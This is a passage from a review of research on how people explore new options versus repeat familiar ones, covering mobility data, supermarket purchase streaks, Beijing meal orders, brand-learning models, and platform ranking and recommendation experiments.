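The model does not represent quality, satisfaction or belief. In the model, "exploration" means any first visit, and its probability depends only on how many places the person has already visited. Song and colleagues suggest that the probability falls as that number grows because fewer unvisited places remain near the person's home and workplace. A diner who tries restaurants to learn about them and then settles on the best would produce a similar decline, so the decline alone is not evidence of learning.

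The model also produces favourites, even though its simulated people don't like any place more than another. Each visit to a place makes another visit there more likely, so the places a person happens to find first tend to become the ones she visits most. With the estimated $\gamma$, the most visited place gets about 2.3 times as many visits as the second most visited. A value learner that treated visit counts as preferences would wrongly infer that a simulated person has strong tastes.

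The model describes averages much better than individuals. *One rule does not fit all* (Napoli, Karsai and Moro, 2024) tested it on phone records from 11 American metropolitan areas and found that individuals deviated from it by more than its own randomness could explain. The people the model described worst explored rarely, but in bursts, much as listeners discover music. Coffee shops, museums and shops were especially common in these bursts, as they would be on a day out. The study also found that people seldom make consecutive return visits to the same restaurant. Going home or to work between two meals ends such a run, so this may have little to do with boredom. *Switching exploration modes in human mobility* (2025) reports that the model also generates networks of places that look very different from real ones, and proposes that people explore differently within a cluster of places than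 when they move between clusters.

Researchers also divide people into "returners" and "explorers", a distinction that *Geometry and Geography of Complex Networks* (2025) credits to Pappalardo and colleagues. A few important places account for most of a returner's characteristic travel distance, while an explorer's depends on many. The distinction is about geography, so a plumber with customers all over the city could be an explorer without ever choosing a destination out of curiosity.

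People also keep finding new places, but their number of regular places does not keep growing. Alessandretti, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence for a Conserved Quantity in Human Mobility*, followed about 40,000 people, most of them for at least a year. They counted a place as familiar if a person had visited it at least twice in the past 20 weeks and spent more than 10 minutes a week there on average. People typically had about 25 familiar places at any time, and this number stayed roughly constant because they dropped old places as they added new ones. When the researchers shuffled the days in each person's record, the number rose, so limited time alone does not explain why it is stable. The original model kept the number constant but failed to reproduce the turnover. Adding a limited memory, so that only recent visits affect returns, reproduced both. The revised model again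 makes no reference to uncertainty.

Only 7 to 20 percent of newly discovered places became familiar, depending on the dataset. A first visit is therefore weak evidence of a lasting preference. Not returning is also weak evidence of dislike, because these places include stations, clinics and restaurants in holiday towns.

None of these visit studies measured how unsure people were about a place before they went, and the recent mobility work has focused on travel patterns and data quality. The measures Gong and colleagues used for books, the number and variance of ratings, would be easy to apply to restaurants, because Yelp's public dataset includes individual ratings with their dates. In Song and colleagues' model, a person's next new place does not depend on what others have said about it. The model would need an extra term, for uncertainty or for the appeal of obscure places, if people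 who had visited the same number of places consistently chose between two restaurants of the same average rating, price, age and distance by trying the one whose quality was less certain. Phone records could then show how often they went back.

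## Repeat purchases: habit, variety seeking and learning

Supermarket shoppers buy coffee, bread and washing powder repeatedly, so their records can show how the chance of switching changes with each repeat purchase. In 2017, Peter Riefer, Bradley Love and colleagues from University College London (UCL) and the data company dunnhumby published a very large study of such records. They found that the longer people had bought the same product, the less likely they were to switch. They saw this as the reverse of uncertainty-driven exploration, in which people grow more curious about other options the longer they stay with one.

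Shoppers seem to reliably favor the product they bought last, but either habit or learning which products they like could produce this pattern. Customers of a food platform in Beijing instead tend to avoid the seller they used last. Neither pattern shows whether people explore on purpose.

### Long streaks in the supermarket

The supermarket data came from Clubcard, the loyalty scheme of the British chain Tesco. Love told Bainbridge in the interview *When people are willing to try new products* that the researchers examined the purchases of more than 280,000 people over several years. The purchases fell into six categories: beer, bread, coffee, toilet paper, washing detergent and yogurt. The researchers kept only people with at least 50 purchases in a category, which left 39,105 to 79,988 purchase histories per category.

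Their model predicts whether a shopper will switch from a single number, her current streak. As a formula, a logistic regression of this kind is

$$\ln\frac{P_{\text{switch}}}{1-P_{\text{switch}}}=a+bn$$

where $n$ is the number of times in a row she has bought the same product, $a$ is how readily she switches in general, and $b$ is the effect of each further repeat. A negative $b$ means that she becomes less likely to switch as the streak grows. Most shoppers showed this pattern, and about 10 percent showed the opposite one. Shoppers who showed it strongly in one category tended to do so in others.

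The researchers also ran two coupon studies. The first had data only on redeemed coupons, so they compared how quickly people used them. Shoppers on long streaks redeemed coupons for their usual product faster and coupons for a novel product more slowly. In the second, the researchers sent coupons to thousands of people. Those who had recently switched brands were twice as likely to use a coupon to try a new product, according to *New model predicts when people are willing to try new things* (2017), a UCL press release.

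The coupon data confirm that streak length predicts openness to new products, but they don't show that long streaks reduce it. People who switch often are more likely than loyal customers both to have switched recently and to use a coupon for an unfamiliar yogurt. Redemption speed has a similar problem, because shoppers on long streaks may buy their usual product more often.

### What a learner would do on the same shelves

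The claim of a contradiction is based on a comparison with laboratory games. According to the press release, people in studies with monetary rewards became more likely to choose an uncertain reward the longer they had stuck with a known one. This makes sense if the rewards keep changing, because what players knew about the other options goes out of date.

How much this matters in a supermarket depends on how fast the products change. Suppose a shopper expects 7 out of 10 from her usual coffee and 6 from a rival, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. Under the uncertainty bonus rule with $\beta=1$ and $\tau=1$, she buys the rival 27 percent of the time. If the rival's quality typically drifts by half a point between purchases, her standard deviation for it grows to 1.8 after 12 purchases of her usual brand, and the chance that she switches rises to 58 percent. If it drifts by a tenth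 of a point, which seems more realistic for ground coffee, the chance rises only to 29 percent. An increase that small would be easy to miss, and other influences could easily reverse it.

One such force is the mix of shoppers. Suppose half of all shoppers switch on 10 percent of occasions, half switch on 50 percent, and nobody changes. After a single purchase, the average chance of switching is 30 percent. It falls to 19 percent among people who have bought the same product three times in a row and 12 percent after six times, because those who remain are mostly loyal shoppers. Riefer and colleagues answered this objection by pointing out that their model is simple enough to fit to each shopper separately, so loyal people are compared with themselves.

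But the same arithmetic can apply within one person. Suppose that half the coffees a shopper tries suit her and half don't, and that she switches away from the good ones 10 percent of the time and from the poor ones 50 percent of the time. Her chance of switching then falls from 30 to 12 percent over six purchases, as before. She is learning about a stable market, and her liking for each coffee stays the same after the first cup. We cannot detect this by fitting one $a$ and one $b$ to her whole record, because the model has no term for how much she likes a particular product.

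Love observes that shoppers explored at the same rate in the first two and a half years as in the last two and a half, which counts against the simplest version of this account. If they had all started out ignorant and gradually found their favourites, exploration should have declined. But adults have usually been buying bread and toilet paper for years before a study begins, so most of the initial learning may have been over. New and discontinued products could also have kept shoppers trying things at a low, steady rate. *Shoppers like what they know*, Todd's (2017) commentary on the study, points out that people can benefit from trying new items when products keep changing. But a new coffee is equally unknown to someone on her second repeat purchase and someone on her twentieth. It gives both a reason to explore without making the shopper on her twentieth more curious than the other.

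Prices, which the model leaves out along with time of day and location, may also contribute. If two rival coffees are discounted one after the other, a bargain hunter will switch several times within a month and then return to her usual brand. Because her switches are clustered, a new streak tends to end soon and a long one tends to continue, regardless of what she has learned.

A convincing test of a simple uncertainty bonus would need products whose quality changes noticeably, and would compare short and long streaks with the same product, by the same shopper, at similar prices. If she still switched less as her information about the alternatives grew older, that would count strongly against the bonus. The existing result doesn't meet those conditions, but it does show that any bonus for neglected products is too weak, in these six categories, to outweigh whatever keeps people buying the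 same thing.

### When choices change preferences

Riefer and colleagues attribute their findings to coherency maximisation, meaning that people adjust their preferences to match what they have already chosen. Love's example is that someone who drives a BMW becomes a BMW person. On this view, a shopper may first pick up a brand for no particular reason, and each purchase then makes her like it a little more. *Exploratory decision-making in complex environments* (Riefer and Love, 2016), the doctoral thesis behind the study, also reports two laboratory experiments in which people judged outcomes subjectively, and interprets them in the same way.

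Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, turned the idea into a model. Each option has a list of attributes, such as a beer's hop content or the colour of its label, and each person has an ideal point $p$ in the space of those attributes. The appeal of option $i$ is

$$a_i=-\gamma\sqrt{\sum_j w_j(o_{ij}-p_j)^2}$$

where $o_{ij}$ is the option's value on attribute $j$, $w_j$ is how much attention the person pays to that attribute, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly distance from the ideal reduces the appeal. Softmax turns the appeals into choice probabilities. After each choice, the model shifts $p$ and $w$ in the direction that would have made the choice more likely. With two options, the size of the shift is proportional to one minus the probability the model had given to the choice, so unexpected choices change preferences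 most and the tenth purchase in a row changes them very little.

The model includes no rewards. Hornsby and Love simulated 10,000 choices between two kinds of product that shared one attribute and differed on the other, like two beers that taste the same but have different labels. The simulated consumer began with no preference, happened to choose one kind more often early on, and ended up strongly preferring it. By then, most of its attention had moved to the attribute that differed.

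They then ran two experiments. In the first, 966 people designed a toy robot by choosing between features, and met a second robot made of all the features they had rejected. Both robots turned around to reveal random patterns on their backs. Participants liked the pattern unique to their own robot slightly more than the pattern both robots shared (effect size $r$ = 0.09), and moderately more than the pattern unique to the other robot ($r$ = 0.39), which they liked least. But the second robot also frowned, and participants learned that it disliked their design. They may have liked its pattern less because the robot seemed unfriendly, and not because they had rejected its features.

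In the second experiment, 953 Americans voted for one of two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. The chosen candidate then revealed a randomly assigned view on abortion, immigration or trade. On a scale from 1 to 100, where higher numbers meant more agreement with the right-wing view, participants' median answer was 56 when their candidate held that view and 39 when their candidate held the left-wing one. The gap was 32.5 points among Republicans and 8.5 among Democrats, though the gap among Democrats fell just short of statistical significance. Because the views were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that a choice can affect what people say they believe. However, the question asked how far participants agreed with "your candidate's" opinion and showed the candidate's face beside the scale, so some may have been expressing loyalty.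 The experiment also took only about five minutes, whereas the supermarket streaks lasted for months.

Love says that exploring seems to reset the cycle, so that one switch makes another more likely. Hornsby and Love's model doesn't obviously predict this. Unless preferences change very quickly, one different purchase after thirty identical ones should move the ideal point only slightly, and the shopper should soon return to her old brand. The supermarket study's regression can't show which happens, because its only predictor returns to zero after every switch, whether the shopper had a three-year habit or none. A better test would be to count how many shoppers return to their old brand within a few purchases of switching.

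Even if coherency maximisation explains the streaks, shoppers may also explore. Hornsby and Love treat coherency maximisation and exploration as independent mechanisms, and suggest that consumers in their model could use directed exploration instead of the occasional random choices in their simulation. Each purchase might make a shopper fonder of her usual coffee and slightly more curious about the others, but the supermarket records show only the net effect. Such a shopper could well respond to uncertainty as Deliveroo customers appear to when they choose among unfamiliar restaurants.

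### Lunch orders in Beijing

People tire of eating the same food sooner than they tire of buying the same toilet paper. Zhang (2023), in *Essays on Quantitative Marketing*, a dissertation with a chapter co-written with Carol Hengheng Lu and Zhijie Lin, studied a Beijing platform on which people sold home-cooked meals to their neighbours. The data cover 125,646 orders, mostly for workday lunches, placed by 6,629 frequent customers from November 2016 to January 2017. The platform recorded which sellers it showed each customer and in what order, so Zhang did not have to assume which sellers each customer had seen listed. On an average day, a customer had 14 kitchens to choose from.

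Zhang reports that customers switched 81 percent of the time. On the next day that customers opened the app after an order, they ordered from the same kitchen in 19 percent of cases, ordered from a different kitchen in 36 percent, and did not order on the platform in 45 percent. Zhang counts the cases with no order as switching because those customers must have eaten something else. When customers did order, they chose a different kitchen about 65 percent of the time.

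To test whether this switching exceeded chance, Zhang shuffled each customer's sequence of choices 100 times, much as the Darwin study did with his reading list. The shuffled sequences averaged 64 percent switches, compared with 81 percent in the real ones, and 79 percent of customers switched more often than in their own shuffled records. But the shuffling doesn't account for the days when sellers were open. The sellers were mostly homemakers and retired people, and the average kitchen was available about four days a week. A customer whose favourite cook works on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays can't order from her two days in a row, but a shuffled sequence can put those orders next to each other.

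Zhang therefore also estimated a choice model that includes only the kitchens on the customer's screen that day. Leaving out some control variables, customer $i$'s utility from kitchen $j$ on day $t$ is

$$u_{ijt}=\beta_{ij}-\alpha_i p_{jt}+\eta r_{ijt}+\gamma_i\mathbf{1}(s_{it}=j)+\epsilon_{ijt}$$

where $\beta_{ij}$ is her lasting taste for the kitchen, $p_{jt}$ its price, $r_{ijt}$ its position in the list and $\epsilon_{ijt}$ a random influence. The indicator $\mathbf{1}(s_{it}=j)$ is 1 if she chose the same kitchen last time. A negative $\gamma_i$ means that she seeks variety, and a positive one means inertia.

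The average $\gamma$ was −0.198, so having just ordered from a kitchen lowers the average customer's odds of choosing it over another by about 18 percent. This is roughly the effect of moving the kitchen five places down the list. Avoiding the repeat is worth about 9 yuan to her, or 19.9 percent of a typical order. Zhang concludes that 67.2 percent of customers seek variety and 32.8 percent have inertia. Zhang got these shares by assuming that $\gamma_i$ follows a normal distribution and estimating that 67.2 percent of it lies below zero, not by counting customers. In the versions of the model that test for learning and for new sellers, the distribution is wider and the share below zero drops to about 60 percent.

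Almost two thirds of customers, however, switched between regional cuisines less often than in the shuffled sequences. They seem to have looked for variety among cooks who made the kind of food they liked.

### Could the Beijing customers have been learning?

A customer might also leave a kitchen because she has learned enough about it. To test this, Zhang let the effect of the last choice vary with how many times the customer had already ordered from that kitchen. If switching came from learning, people should switch away less from kitchens they know well, because they have less left to learn. The effect changed by an estimated −0.0023 per earlier order, with a standard error of 0.0019. Even at the end of the 95 percent interval most favourable to the learning explanation, ten earlier orders would reduce the average penalty for repeating the last choice, 0.18, by only about 0.014. Customers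 avoided repeating an order about as much when they knew the kitchen well as when they didn't, which points to boredom.

This is fairly strong evidence against slow learning, but it could miss fast learning. The average customer placed 19 orders with 9 kitchens, about two per kitchen. If customers learn most of what they want to know from the first meal, a linear effect of later orders will barely capture that learning. Zhang also selected frequent customers who had used the platform for more than three months, so they had presumably tried many nearby kitchens already.

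The second test is whether customers leave a familiar kitchen more often when more new kitchens appear in the list, as they should if they leave to discover better ones. Zhang found no significant effect, but the estimate is imprecise (−0.0051 per new kitchen, with a standard error of 0.0255). The 95 percent interval includes an effect large enough for four new kitchens to more than double the average penalty, so the result is compatible with either no interest in new sellers or a good deal of it.

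Timing can also help separate boredom from learning, as it could in the Deliveroo orders. When Zhang added the number of days since the last order from the kitchen to the model, the penalty shrank by 0.0196 per day, which would cancel it after about ten days. This is roughly what we would expect if people were bored with a lunch, although the estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

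All of these tests examine why customers leave the last kitchen, not where they go next. Zhang's model has no term for kitchens that a customer has never used, so if a customer left one kitchen out of boredom and then picked an untried one out of curiosity, the model would not capture the curiosity. About half of the orders went to a kitchen that did not appear earlier in the customer's record, though some of these were probably not true first tries. Adding an indicator for untried kitchens and the number of reviews each one had would test for exploration much more directly.

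Zhang also simulated what would happen if the platform took boredom into account when ranking kitchens. One figure from this exercise, 18.2 percent, is easy to misread. An abstract for a seminar on the work, *Variety Seeking in High-Frequency Consumption*, gives it as an increase in revenue. In the dissertation it is the ratio

$$\frac{R_{\text{with variety}}-R_{\text{without variety}}}{R_{\text{with variety}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

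where each $R$ is revenue under a different ranking: one based on each customer's tastes including her wish for variety, one based on her tastes alone, and one in random order. If the best ranking raised revenue by 10 percent over a random one, the allowance for variety would account for 1.8 points of that. When Zhang let customers differ in how much they seek variety, the share fell to 13.0 percent.

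### Models that estimate what buyers learn

Economists and marketing researchers have also built models in which learning drives brand choice. These structural learning models assume that a buyer has a belief about each brand, updates it after every use, and chooses on the basis of her current beliefs. If her initial standard deviation is $s_0$ and a single use is a noisy signal with standard deviation $\sigma$, then her variance after $n$ uses is

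$$s_n^2=\left(\frac{1}{s_0^2}+\frac{n}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1}$$

If $s_0$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, her standard deviation falls to 0.71 after one use and 0.45 after four. The researcher estimates $s_0$ and $\sigma$ from purchases. A large $s_0$ means buyers started with a lot to learn, and a small $\sigma$ means they learned it quickly.

Purchase records don't include buyers' beliefs, so the evidence for learning has to come from differences between experienced and inexperienced buyers. This evidence is cleanest when the researcher can observe buyers from the start. In 2003, Daniel Ackerberg published a study of a newly launched yogurt, using data on households' purchases and the television advertisements they had seen. Advertising mainly affected people who had not yet tried the yogurt, which suggests that the advertisements gave information people no longer needed once they had tried it.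 If the advertisements had worked by making the yogurt more prestigious, they should also have influenced people who already ate it.

In a 2005 study, Gregory Crawford and Matthew Shum used prescriptions for anti-ulcer drugs to follow patients through a course of treatment. Patients differed considerably in which drug worked for them, and the estimates imply that learning from early prescriptions greatly reduced how much patients lost by not knowing which drug would suit them. The model also separates symptom relief from cure, because patients who recover stop taking the drug. The end of a run of purchases may therefore mean that the drug worked. Doctors help choose the drug, so switching reflects their learning as well as the patients'.

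For an established brand, a temporary discount can help distinguish between these explanations for repeat purchases. Suppose it persuades many shoppers to try a detergent they had never bought. If they learn from the trial, some should go on to buy the detergent regularly and the rest should never buy it again. Inertia would raise sales on the next shopping trip, but the effect would then fade, while variety seeking would lower sales on that trip. Coherency maximisation would raise sales even among shoppers who found the detergent mediocre.

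### Do buyers pay to find out?

Someone can learn from her purchases without ever buying anything in order to learn. Structural models express the difference by comparing two kinds of buyer. A myopic buyer chooses the brand that looks best for today and learns by accident. A forward-looking buyer also counts what today's purchase will teach her. In simplified form, the value she places on brand $j$ is

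$$W_j=m_j-\frac{\rho}{2}s_j^2+\delta I_j$$

where $\rho$ is her aversion to risk, $I_j$ is how much she expects the information to improve her later purchases, and $\delta$ is the weight she gives to the future. For a myopic buyer $\delta$ is zero. The second term makes uncertain brands less attractive and the third makes them more attractive, so the uncertainty bonus in the earlier choice rules corresponds to the balance of the two. A forward-looking buyer who dislikes risk may show no bonus at all.

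Suppose a shopper values her usual brand at exactly 7 points. She expects a new brand to be worth 6, with a standard deviation of 2, and one trial would reveal its true value. If she considers only the current purchase, she will stay with her usual brand even if she is risk-neutral, because she expects the new one to be 1 point worse. But after a trial she could buy whichever brand is better, which would gain her an average of about 0.40 points per purchase over staying with her usual brand. The trial is therefore worthwhile if she expects to buy the product at least three more times afterwards.

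In 1996, Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane estimated two models of detergent purchases, a forward-looking one in which buyers may try a brand to learn about it, and one without this deliberate exploration. The forward-looking model fitted better by the usual statistical tests, but the two gave similar estimates and similar predictions about marketing, so the support for deliberate exploration is weak. Buyers were also averse to risk, which discouraged them from trying unfamiliar brands.

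Another difficulty with forward-looking models is that finding the best plan is so hard that few people could plausibly do it while shopping. "They're assuming consumers can make decisions that computers can't solve," John Hauser told PsyPost, a psychology news site. In 2015 Hauser, Song Lin and Juanjuan Zhang proposed a simpler rule. The buyer gives each brand a score that depends only on what she knows about that brand, including how uncertain she is, and buys the one with the highest score. This index rule resembles the upper confidence bound. In a test on almost 3,400 purchases by 262 households that bought diapers, the rule fitted as well as an approximately optimal plan and better than myopic learning.

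The diaper study is the better evidence that buyers value information in advance, because it shows that a simple rule can capture their behaviour. But its comparison with a myopic model depends on the rest of the model being right. If parents like new brands for their novelty, or pick up whichever brand is on offer, a model that rewards uncertainty may fit better even if nobody is trying to learn. Researchers also usually have to assume a value for $\delta$, the weight people give to the future, because purchase records alone rarely reveal it.

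A stronger test would use something that changes the value of information about a product but not its appeal today, such as how long a family will keep buying diapers. Parents of a newborn have years of purchases ahead, while parents of a nearly toilet-trained child have only a few weeks. If both know equally little about a brand and see it at the same price, the newborn's parents should be more willing to try it only if parents take later purchases into account.

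### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the explanations for a shopper whose options and prices stay much the same. Learning appears twice because it predicts opposite behaviour in stable and changing markets. Inertia here means that only the last purchase affects the next, whereas under coherency maximisation the effect builds up over many purchases.

| Explanation | Switching as a streak grows | Where switches go | Return to known options |
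|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, stable products | Falls, as she drops products that don't suit her | Untried products, especially ones like past successes | Settles on the best one found and rarely leaves it |
| Learning, changing products | Rises, as her knowledge of the others goes out of date | New products and those she hasn't tried for longest | Goes back to old products to see if they have improved |
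| Variety seeking | High from the start; rises if boredom builds up | Anything she hasn't had recently, familiar or not | Likely within days or weeks, once boredom wears off |
| Inertia | Low from the start, then flat | No particular direction | No special pull towards the old product beyond her lasting tastes |
| Coherency maximisation | Falls, as each purchase strengthens the preference | Products that share attributes with recent purchases | Likely after one detour, less so after a long run with another product |

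## Hidden choice sets, platform rankings and experiments on exposure

The Beijing lunch platform recorded which kitchens each customer saw, but with most order and play logs, researchers have to guess what else a person could have chosen. A wrong guess can make people look curious when they aren't. Platforms also decide which options people see first, so someone may try a new restaurant only because it was at the top of the list. Experiments that change what people see can measure this influence, but companies usually run them to learn whether recommendations increase engagement, and rarely to learn why people accept them.

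### Why a choice model needs the options not taken

Under softmax, the probability of a choice depends on the value of everything else on offer. The customer from the first section expects 7 out of 10 from her favourite restaurant and 6 from a new one, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. Without an uncertainty bonus, she orders from the new place 27 percent of the time when both are open. If her favourite is closed one evening in five and she orders from the new place on those evenings, the new place will get 42 percent of her orders overall. A researcher who fits the model to her order log, assuming that both restaurants were always open and that $\tau=1$, would estimate $\beta$ at 0.44 when its true value is zero.

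The error can also go the other way. If a customer scrolled through 20 well-known restaurants but a researcher assumes she considered all 155 in her city, the customer will seem to avoid obscure places that she never saw.

Companies face the same problem when they predict sales. *Customer Choice Models versus Machine Learning Finding Optimal Product Displays on Alibaba* (2022) describes how the usual system at Alibaba, a Chinese retailer, estimated the chance that a customer would buy each product without considering which other products would appear beside it. Such a system cannot represent substitution, where someone buys one kettle because the page doesn't show a better one. In a week-long test on real customers, the researchers compared this system with a multinomial logit model, which applies softmax to the features of the products and the customer. In that model, adding a good kettle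 to the page lowers the predicted sales of the others.

Researchers who have no record of which options people were shown must construct a choice set. For the Deliveroo orders, *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior* used 821 sets of at least five real restaurants, grouped by city and cuisine. The models in the book study instead compare each choice with a single invented option, a method Gong and colleagues took from the Deliveroo study.

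### An invented option that looks too familiar

As noted earlier, using an average book as the alternative in the Amazon analysis may favour a model with an uncertainty bonus, whatever the reader's motives. Gong and colleagues did not estimate the size of this bias, but their published distances allow a rough calculation.

For two books $x$ and $x'$ picked independently at random from a catalogue with average point $\bar{x}$,

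$$E\lVert x-x'\rVert^2=2\,E\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2$$

where $E$ stands for the average over all such picks. Random pairs of books were 1.301 apart on average, so a typical book lies about $1.301/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.92, from the average point. This holds whether or not the embeddings have length 1. Readers' actual next books were 1.170 from the previous one, with a standard deviation of 0.155. If those distances follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of real next books were further away than 0.92.

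The effect on the model grows with the reader's history. Suppose that a reader has rated $n$ books, that any two of them have similarity $c$, and that a candidate for her next choice has similarity $k$ to each. The Gaussian process variance of the candidate is then

$$s^2=1-\frac{nk^2}{1+\sigma^2+(n-1)c}$$

Suppose she sticks to her favourite subjects and is indifferent to uncertainty. She has rated 30 books, all 1.17 apart, and her next book is also 1.17 from each of them. With the study's settings ($\lambda$, $\tau$, $\beta$ and $\sigma^2$ all equal to 1), the standard deviation for her next book is 0.74. The table shows how often a model with a bonus would predict that she chooses that book over different alternatives, if she expects to like both equally.

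| Alternative to her actual choice | Distance from her past books | Standard deviation | Predicted probability of her actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented book with average features | 0.92 | 0.48 | 56% |
| The same book, with its embedding rescaled to length 1 | 1.11 | 0.69 | 51% |
| Real book picked at random | 1.30 | 0.82 | 48% |

When the alternative is the invented book, the uncertainty bonus improves the fit even for a reader who doesn't care about uncertainty. A steady probability of 56 percent corresponds to a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.17, higher than the full model's 0.107 on Amazon. Even after only five books, the probability is 54 percent and the pseudo-$R^2$ is 0.10. The invented option could therefore account for the whole gain from the uncertainty bonus on Amazon.

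The calculation is rough because it treats all of a reader's books as equally far apart and leaves out her ratings. Rescaling the average book to length 1, as the language model does with real books, would remove most of the bias. When the alternative is a random real book, the bonus makes the fit worse, because this reader's choices are more familiar than a random book would be. So the same reader can appear to like or dislike uncertainty, depending on the alternative.

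The Deliveroo models probably have a milder version of the same bias. Whatever features describe the restaurants, the average restaurant is closer to most of them than they are to one another, but this pattern is less consistent when there are only a handful of features than when there are 384. With four independent, bell-shaped features, about 19 percent of real restaurants would be closer to a given past choice than the average restaurant is, compared with almost none if there were several hundred features.

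Repeat orders create a bias in the opposite direction. Under the same settings, a customer's standard deviation for a restaurant is 0.45 after four orders from it, compared with 0.81 for an invented average restaurant with a similarity of 0.65 to it. A bonus then makes the invented restaurant more attractive. Before accounting for how much she likes the food, the model would give a fifth order from the same restaurant a probability of only 41 percent. The direction of the net bias is hard to predict because it depends on the mix of first and repeat orders and on how the model handles repeats.

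Researchers could check for the problem by simulating customers who ignore uncertainty, running their choices through the same analysis, and measuring how much a bonus appears to improve the fit. They could also replace the invented option with several real ones that were on sale that day and about equally popular.

### Platforms that promote the unfamiliar

Even a complete list of the restaurants on offer would not show which ones a customer noticed. Restaurants near the top of the screen get more attention, and delivery companies often put new restaurants there. Deliveroo's help page for restaurants, *How are new restaurants ranked on the restaurant list?*, says the company moves new restaurants up the list for their first 30 days. Its competitor Just Eat does the same for the first couple of weeks and also labels them as new.

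New restaurants have few ratings, so giving them a better position under the 30-day rule makes customers more likely to see restaurants of uncertain quality. The Deliveroo log covers 59 days in early 2018. If the company already had the rule, any restaurant that joined from early January onwards had a better position for some or all of its time in the log. Customers who ordered from whatever was near the top would appear to favour restaurants of uncertain quality.

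According to Deliveroo's *Other Policies* (2026), the ranking also considers whether a restaurant is running a promotion, and the company's revenue and costs can influence it. Restaurants can pay for a place in a "Featured" row, and new and top-rated restaurants have separate rows. The top-rated row may steer customers towards well-known places and so hide real interest in unfamiliar ones. Deliveroo's *How do I appear higher in the restaurant list?* adds that the company uses the behaviour of similar customers, and the effect of this could be mistaken for a customer's own generalisation.

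A platform may also use an uncertainty bonus itself. *food discovery with uber eats* (2019), a blog post that reproduces text from Uber, describes how the company used an upper confidence bound to give more exposure to restaurants that few customers had seen, so that it could learn how well they sell. But if customers usually order from the first few restaurants on the screen, their orders will show the same preference for uncertain options that directed exploration predicts.

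The Beijing data suggest how large the effect could be. In Zhang's model, moving a kitchen down five places reduced the odds of an order by about 18 percent, so moving it up ten places would raise them by about half. If the new restaurant in the first example got that boost and a researcher left position out of the model, the estimate of $\beta$ would be too high by about 0.26.

*The impact of altering restaurant and menu option position on food selected*, a randomised trial on a simulated delivery platform, supports the idea that position itself affects choice. Giving restaurants with lower-energy food more prominent positions reduced the energy content of the food participants selected by 13.2 percent (95 percent interval 9.5 to 17.1). Changing only the order of dishes within menus reduced it by 6.8 percent. Participants did not have to eat what they selected, and real customers with established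 favourites may pay less attention to the order of the list.

The 30-day rule also allows a test without a new experiment. On its 31st day, a restaurant loses its boost, but customers know hardly any more about it than the day before, so a sharp drop in first orders would measure the effect of exposure. If the restaurant still got more first orders than an older one with the same average rating and a similar position, the reason could be uncertainty, novelty or opening discounts.

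### The Spotify podcast experiment

Platforms can measure the effect of exposure directly by randomising what people see. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyses an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, they all had a "Podcasts to Try" row near the top of the app's Home page. In the control group, the row showed the ten podcasts most popular with people of the listener's age group, gender and country. In the treatment group, it showed ten that a neural network had picked for each listener, based mainly on the music they played.

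The table shows the difference between the treatment and control groups. Diversity within listeners is the entropy of the categories each person played, measured only for people who played at least one podcast.

| Outcome | All plays | Plays from the Home page | Plays from elsewhere in the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast plays per person | +28.9% | +55.8% | +10.5% |
| Diversity within listeners | −11.5% | −17.7% | −3.3% |
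| Differences between listeners | +6.0% | +14.0% | No clear change |

Most people in both groups ignored the row. The control group averaged 0.077 plays per person, and personalisation added 0.022, or one extra play for every 45 people. The increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Holtz and colleagues estimate that these people played 1.5 podcasts on average, while people who would have tried one anyway played slightly fewer with personalised recommendations.

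Each listener's first podcast play on Spotify counted as a first try, though some had probably heard podcasts in other apps. Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, the recommendations explain why more people in the treatment group tried a podcast, not a difference in curiosity. In a log that omitted the recommendations, the treatment group would look more exploratory.

The experiment does not show why people accepted the recommendations, because the treatment changed two things at once. A personalised podcast probably matched the listener's interests better than the most popular podcasts did, so choosing it could be exploitation. It was probably also less well known, so the listener may have been less sure about it. The fall in diversity also does not show that listeners became less curious, since the network may have offered them a narrower range.

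Holtz and colleagues interpret the change in plays outside the Home page as a sign that recommendations can affect what people look for on their own, but there is a simpler possible explanation. The row disappeared once a person had played or followed a podcast, so someone who liked the first episode she played may have had to find the next one in her library or through search. Those plays would count as plays outside the Home page even if she never looked for a new podcast.

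### What recommendations tell people

A recommendation makes people notice an item and suggests that they might like it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated these effects on the film site MovieLens. They randomised which films each person saw as recommendations and asked people what they believed about films they had not watched. Recommendations increased viewing by more than exposure alone could explain. They also changed people's beliefs, which helped explain what people watched. Recommendations reduced uncertainty about the films people had been least sure about.

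This is hard to reconcile with a simple uncertainty bonus. If a recommendation only made people less unsure about a film, the bonus would make them less likely to watch it. So either the recommendations also made people expect to like the films more, or people preferred films they were surer about. Aridor and colleagues also found that recommendations led people to seek out more information. A curious person who reads about a film and then decides not to watch it has explored without producing a viewing record.

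Asking about beliefs also helps to establish what would have happened without a recommendation. Someone who enjoyed the action film *John Wick*, for example, would probably watch the sequel unprompted, but a system that predicts ratings will still recommend it. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019), which gives this example, argues that a recommender should predict what the person would choose unprompted, and then offer the information most likely to lead her to something better. Researchers can use the same prediction to separate the first tries that a platform caused from those that would have happened anyway.

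### When the system explores

Engineers who build recommenders often use "exploration" to mean that the system shows people items whose appeal it cannot yet predict and learns from their responses. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish user exploration, which introduces people to unfamiliar content, from item exploration, which helps new or obscure items find an audience. For user exploration, they cite Chen and colleagues (2021), who studied how it helps people discover new interests and how it affects the diversity and serendipity of recommendations. Neither kind requires the person to choose anything for the sake of learning.

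Su and colleagues at Google studied item exploration on a short-video platform with billions of users. An ordinary A/B test, which compares random groups of users, cannot measure how exploration affects the catalogue, because a video that becomes popular in one group then reaches the other. So they split the videos as well as the users. For example, 5 percent of users would see only a random 5 percent of the videos, and a control group of the same size would see only a different random 5 percent.

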